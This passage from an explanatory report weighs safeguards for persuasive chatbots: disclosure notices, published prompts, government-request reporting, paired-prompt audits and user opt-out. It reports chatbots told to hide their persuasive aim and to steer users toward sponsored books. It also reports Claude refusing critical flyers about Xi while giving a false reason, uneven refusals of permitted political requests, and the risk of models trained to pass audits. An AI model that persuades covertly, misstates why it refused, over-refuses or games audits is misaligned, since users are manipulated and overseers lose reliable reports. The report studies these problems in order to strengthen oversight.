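A hostile minister could exploit this by withholding the committee's funding or leaving its seats empty until the target expired. Letting members stay until they are replaced makes this harder, and so would fixing the budget for several years. If the target expires anyway, the chatbot should stop persuading and go back to answering questions from the published evidence. The minister would then have stopped the chatbot from promoting the vaccine to parents, without getting it to argue against the vaccine.

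## Disclosure, audits and user choice as safeguards

Even if a committee writes good rules for a health chatbot, a parent who uses it can't see whether the provider follows them. But providers can also tell users what the chatbot is trying to make them believe, outsiders can test its answers, and users can switch it off or use a different one. These safeguards also work for chatbots that no committee oversees, which is nearly all of them.

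### Telling users what the chatbot is for

The simplest notice tells users that they are talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this since 2 August 2026. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its prompt, which had worked especially well in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, instructed it to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

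One group got no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and also read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and what its instructions were, including the instruction to conceal its goal.

| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy (out of 100) |
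|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, the chatbot's goal and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of each group realised they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for written messages about policy. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the messages were about as persuasive with them as without.

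People who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. A health agency that discloses its aim might therefore lose half of the chatbot's effect and some goodwill. But these participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of their reaction was due to that. An agency that hadn't given its chatbot such instructions might lose less.

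Disclosure appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues, so it would probably weaken an accurate case for a vaccine as well as a misleading one. An agency that wants people to judge the case for themselves has to accept this.

Notices have had less effect in other settings. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a chatbot was told to promote those titles, 61.2% of people chose one. Warning people beforehand and labelling the sponsored titles reduced this to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant.

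In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. Some participants saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less, but they were about as sure as the other participants that they had been right, and no more willing to make amends.

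The notice that worked was the most specific one, naming the exact position and showing the instructions. That may be why it worked, but the topics also differed, and people may care less about being steered towards a book. Until someone compares the notices directly, a health ministry would do better to write "The health ministry runs this chatbot, which will try to persuade you that the measles vaccine is safe" than "Answers may reflect the views of the provider".

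A notice doesn't protect users if the provider lies in it or leaves it out. In one version of the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. Even so, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored title, compared with 22.4% for an ordinary search page that listed those titles near the top, and only about 15% of people noticed any bias in the chatbot. Users can't be expected to detect a hidden aim themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may start ignoring notices once they get used to them.

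### Publishing instructions and principles

Few users will read a system prompt, but journalists and rival companies will if the provider publishes it. Anthropic includes system prompts in its public documentation. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok praised Hitler that July. Publishing the prompts did not prevent this, but it let outsiders quickly find a likely cause, a recent instruction from xAI not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

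But a published prompt doesn't show a belief target that a company put in through post-training or by filtering the training data. Also in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's own posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians, although its system prompt didn't contain an instruction to do so. Businesses that build on someone else's model, such as a pharmacy with a chatbot, also write their own prompts, which stay private unless the business publishes them.

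Documents that set out how a model should behave can shape the model itself, because companies use them in training. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. It also says that Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. A model that avoided discussing a massacre or a side effect without telling the user would break this rule.

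These documents give critics a standard to hold a company to. If a model argues for a political party, users can show that the company promised otherwise. On the FTC's view of disclosure, a company that secretly trained its model to do this might be deceiving its customers. But the company writes the document, interprets it and can change it. Anthropic's constitution covers the general models the company offers to the public but not all of its specialised ones, so a model built for a government agency might follow different rules.

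A behaviour document can also accurately describe a bad policy. If a Chinese company announced that its chatbot upholds core socialist values, users would know about the policy, but the chatbot would be just as restricted.

### Disclosing what governments ask for

A provider may also change its chatbot because an official asked it to. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review the company's content decisions, tried to find out how often this happens. In 2026 it sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 public agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. It chose countries whose governments often ask social media companies to remove posts or hand over data, and whose information laws were practical to use.

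The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the answers users received. It also asked whether they had tried to make a model produce or withhold particular information, or promote or avoid particular opinions and factual claims. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that none of the 16 agencies supplied the information.

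Twelve agencies said they had no such information or no relevant policy: all six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of the four in India, and Britain's Home Office and its communications regulator, Ofcom. Britain's technology department said that answering would cost too much, and did not reply when the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held most of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal. South Africa's communications department never formally replied.

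Some of the twelve may have found nothing because they had never asked a company for anything, so we can't conclude that these governments are secretly rewriting chatbots. But informal pressure may also leave no record, and the public can't tell these two cases apart. The Election Commission's answer is the most worrying, because voters have a strong interest in knowing whether election officials have discussed chatbots' answers with the companies that make them.

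Companies publish more than governments do, but mostly about government requests for user data. Anthropic received 2 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and 20 for other account data. OpenAI received 75 and 224 in the same period, and 146 and 620 in the following six months. These figures would not include a government's request that either company soften its model's answers about a president. OpenAI does have a published policy on requests to restrict content. Asare-Kyei says this policy takes human rights into account and allows the company to inform users.

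Social media companies already disclose more about government demands than AI companies do. Meta, Google and X publish figures on demands to remove content, and since 2024 Meta has told users when it removed their post because of such a demand. AI companies could copy both practices, though a count of formal requests would miss other kinds of government pressure. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) lists investment, procurement and informal influence among the ways governments intervene in AI. A company that changes its chatbot to please a government that is a large customer may have no request to report.

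### Testing with paired prompts

Outsiders can also test a chatbot without anyone's cooperation by running a paired-prompt audit like the one of Chinese models described earlier. If a chatbot writes a leaflet against one president but refuses the same request about another, the wording can't explain the difference.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used this method on ten models from six companies. In March 2026, the researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about national authorities in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The requests covered four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as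 a whole, and the researchers sent every request five times. Each model therefore got 200 of these requests about restrictive governments and 200 about permissive ones.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive governments and 14% of those about permissive ones. For China the figure was 45%, according to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*. But the averages conceal large differences between models:

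| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

A paired test can miss a high overall refusal rate. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally but refused nearly a quarter of all the requests. A model that refused to criticise any government would pass the test perfectly, so auditors need to report how often a model refuses as well as how evenly it treats the groups.

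The models' explanations did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said in one reply that it couldn't critique Xi "or any other political leader", yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board points out that a model's account of why it refused is not reliable evidence of the reason, however confident it sounds. Anthropic's published commitment to political even-handedness would not have revealed this difference either.

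An audit that only counts refusals can miss differences in the advice models give. When the researchers asked for a yes or no on whether to support or protest against a government, the models refused about 41% of the time for both restrictive countries and others. But when they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. This may be reasonable advice, since 57% of the answers advising against protest there mentioned risk, compared with 12% elsewhere. A person asking from Beijing could be in danger, but these requests came from an Australian internet address.

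The Board says it can't determine the cause. The models may have absorbed the pattern from their training data, or developers may have made them cautious about danger or legal trouble, perhaps under pressure from governments. The results for Taiwan suggest that restrictive laws are not the whole explanation. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it (19 of 40), compared with 7.5% of requests about the other four permissive places. Liu and colleagues' audit, described earlier, also had difficulty separating the effects of Chinese law from those of ordinary safety training.

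The study was also limited to requests in English. The researchers used the companies' interfaces for software developers and turned off the extra filters, so the results may not match what people see in an app. The study would have missed a model that censored itself only for users in Thailand. The companies have since released newer models. One table appears to have some rows mixed up, since it shows refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which according to the text never refused a flyer or limerick. Auditors should publish the models' full answers so that others can find such mistakes.

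Auditors could test a chatbot that has a belief target in a similar way. They could ask a vaccine chatbot identically worded questions about the rare side effects of the measles vaccine and of a common painkiller, and check whether it leaves out more for the vaccine. They could ask a debunking chatbot about real conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret drug experiments in the 1950s, leaving out the famous names. Some questions should stay secret until after the test, because a provider could otherwise train its model to pass.

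The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, and to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human rights law. It also wants them to look for restrictions their models have picked up by accident, and to report these to businesses that build on the models. When a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, the Board wants companies to tell users and name the country responsible.

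That last recommendation is the hardest to carry out. A company can attach a notice to a filter it installed on purpose, but not to a tendency its model acquired from training data, because nobody knows when the tendency is affecting an answer. Repeated audits are the only practical way to detect this kind of influence. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that cover many countries and don't depend on the provider's cooperation, since the government that should be supervising the provider may be the one asking for censorship.

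### Letting users choose

Under an opt-in rule, a chatbot argues for its target only if the user asks it to. On a health agency's website, a parent might choose between "Answer my questions" and "Make the case for the measles vaccine". A parent who chooses the second has partly set the goal, much like a user who tells an ordinary assistant "change my mind". A weaker rule lets the chatbot persuade by default but gives users a button to stop it.

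The button that turns a chatbot's persuasion target on or off should not change the facts it gives. Auditors could check this by asking the same questions with the target on and off. If the chatbot mentions a side effect only when the target is off, the persuading version is leaving out information.

A list of people who switched off the vaccine message would also be sensitive. In a child-safety case in the United States, investigators tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts alone. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, considers that request appropriate but warns that others could misuse the technique. What a government can obtain depends partly on what the provider keeps, so a health agency should not store these choices under people's names.

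Competition gives users a choice even if a provider offers none. In the Oversight Board's study, a user whose request Llama 4 Maverick refused could have gone to Grok 4 Fast. As Ball and Hackemann point out, knowing about a model's bias does little good without another model to use.

There may be less variety among chatbots than there seems. A few companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and many products with different names can run on the same model. A company may also apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid maintaining separate versions. Competition doesn't favour the truth, since a rival is free to offer a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories.

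The main objection to user choice is that the people who most need correcting will opt out. Someone who is sure that the measles vaccine causes autism is unlikely to press a button to hear the case for the vaccine. No experiment described here measured whether such people opt out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr paid people to take part and required at least two rounds of conversation, so they could not see who would have avoided the chatbot.

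In an invented example, 1,000 parents who doubt a vaccine visit a clinic's website. If the chatbot starts automatically and hides its aim, all of them talk to it, and their confidence in the vaccine rises by 12 points on average. If it states its aim and waits for them to ask, only 300 talk to it, and their confidence rises by 6 points. The average rise across all 1,000 parents is 1.8 points instead of 12, so disclosure and choice together remove 85% of the effect.

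The clinic would probably lose less than this in practice. Much of the 12 points would fade anyway, and the 700 parents who opted out could still read official web pages or ask an ordinary assistant about the vaccine. If the hidden aim became public, some parents might also stop trusting the clinic about other things.

The objection still has some force during an outbreak, when a few weeks matter and the doubtful parents are the ones whose children are unprotected. Even then, a nurse the parents know could offer them the chatbot and explain what it is for. That would reach some parents who would never press the button, without deceiving anyone.

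### Four cases

To compare the safeguards, suppose that each of four arrangements goes wrong:

- A health agency's measles-vaccine chatbot leaves out a rare side effect.
- A university's debunking chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory that is true.
- A law makes every chatbot follow official health advice, and a minister then rewrites the advice against the evidence.
- A law makes every chatbot uphold national values, and chatbots have to deny a massacre.

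The table includes truth constraints and arm's-length bodies from earlier sections. "Exposes" means that outsiders could discover the problem, but somebody else would have to fix it.

| Safeguard | Measles chatbot | Debunking chatbot | Official health advice | National values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth constraint | Misses it if every remaining claim is true | Helps once good evidence is public | The law overrides it | The law overrides it |
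| Arm's-length body | Stops it, if the body reviews the instructions | Has no authority over the university | Stops it, if ministers can't change the advice | Has no expertise that could settle values |
| Stated target and sponsor | Weakens it | Weakens it | Weakens it, if the law allows a notice | Weakens it, if the law allows a notice |
| Published prompts and principles | Expose a written instruction to omit it | Expose the one-sided goal | Add little to the text of the law | May show how providers apply the law |
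| Published government requests | Miss it, because the agency runs the chatbot | Miss it, because no government is involved | May reveal pressure beyond the law | May reveal pressure beyond the law |
| Paired-prompt audit | Exposes it | Exposes it, if auditors include true theories | Exposes it, if auditors compare countries | Exposes it |
| Opting out | Stops it for those who opt out | Stops it for those who opt out | Fails | Fails |
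| Competing providers | Stop it for those who ask elsewhere | Stop it for those who ask elsewhere | Fail, except for foreign chatbots people can reach | Fail, except for foreign chatbots people can reach |

The measles chatbot and the debunking chatbot can both do harm, but users can switch them off or check their claims elsewhere. A parent who suspects that the agency is hiding something, for example, can ask another chatbot about side effects. This matters for the precedent argument, since people who accept a vaccine chatbot because of these options have a reason to reject both laws, which take the options away.

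In the table, the duty to follow official health advice resembles the national-values mandate, although it looks much closer to the measles chatbot because both concern vaccines and may begin with the same true message. Only an arm's-length body could stop the minister's false advice before it reached users, and a government that can pass the duty can probably also weaken that body. Parliament could reduce the danger by letting providers depart from the advice if they publish their evidence, but providers would then no longer be required to follow it.

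None of the safeguards in the table stops the national-values mandate once it is in force. Courts would have to strike it down, or voters would have to replace the government. Audits would still be useful, because people in other countries can test the chatbots and publish the results where the government can't remove them.
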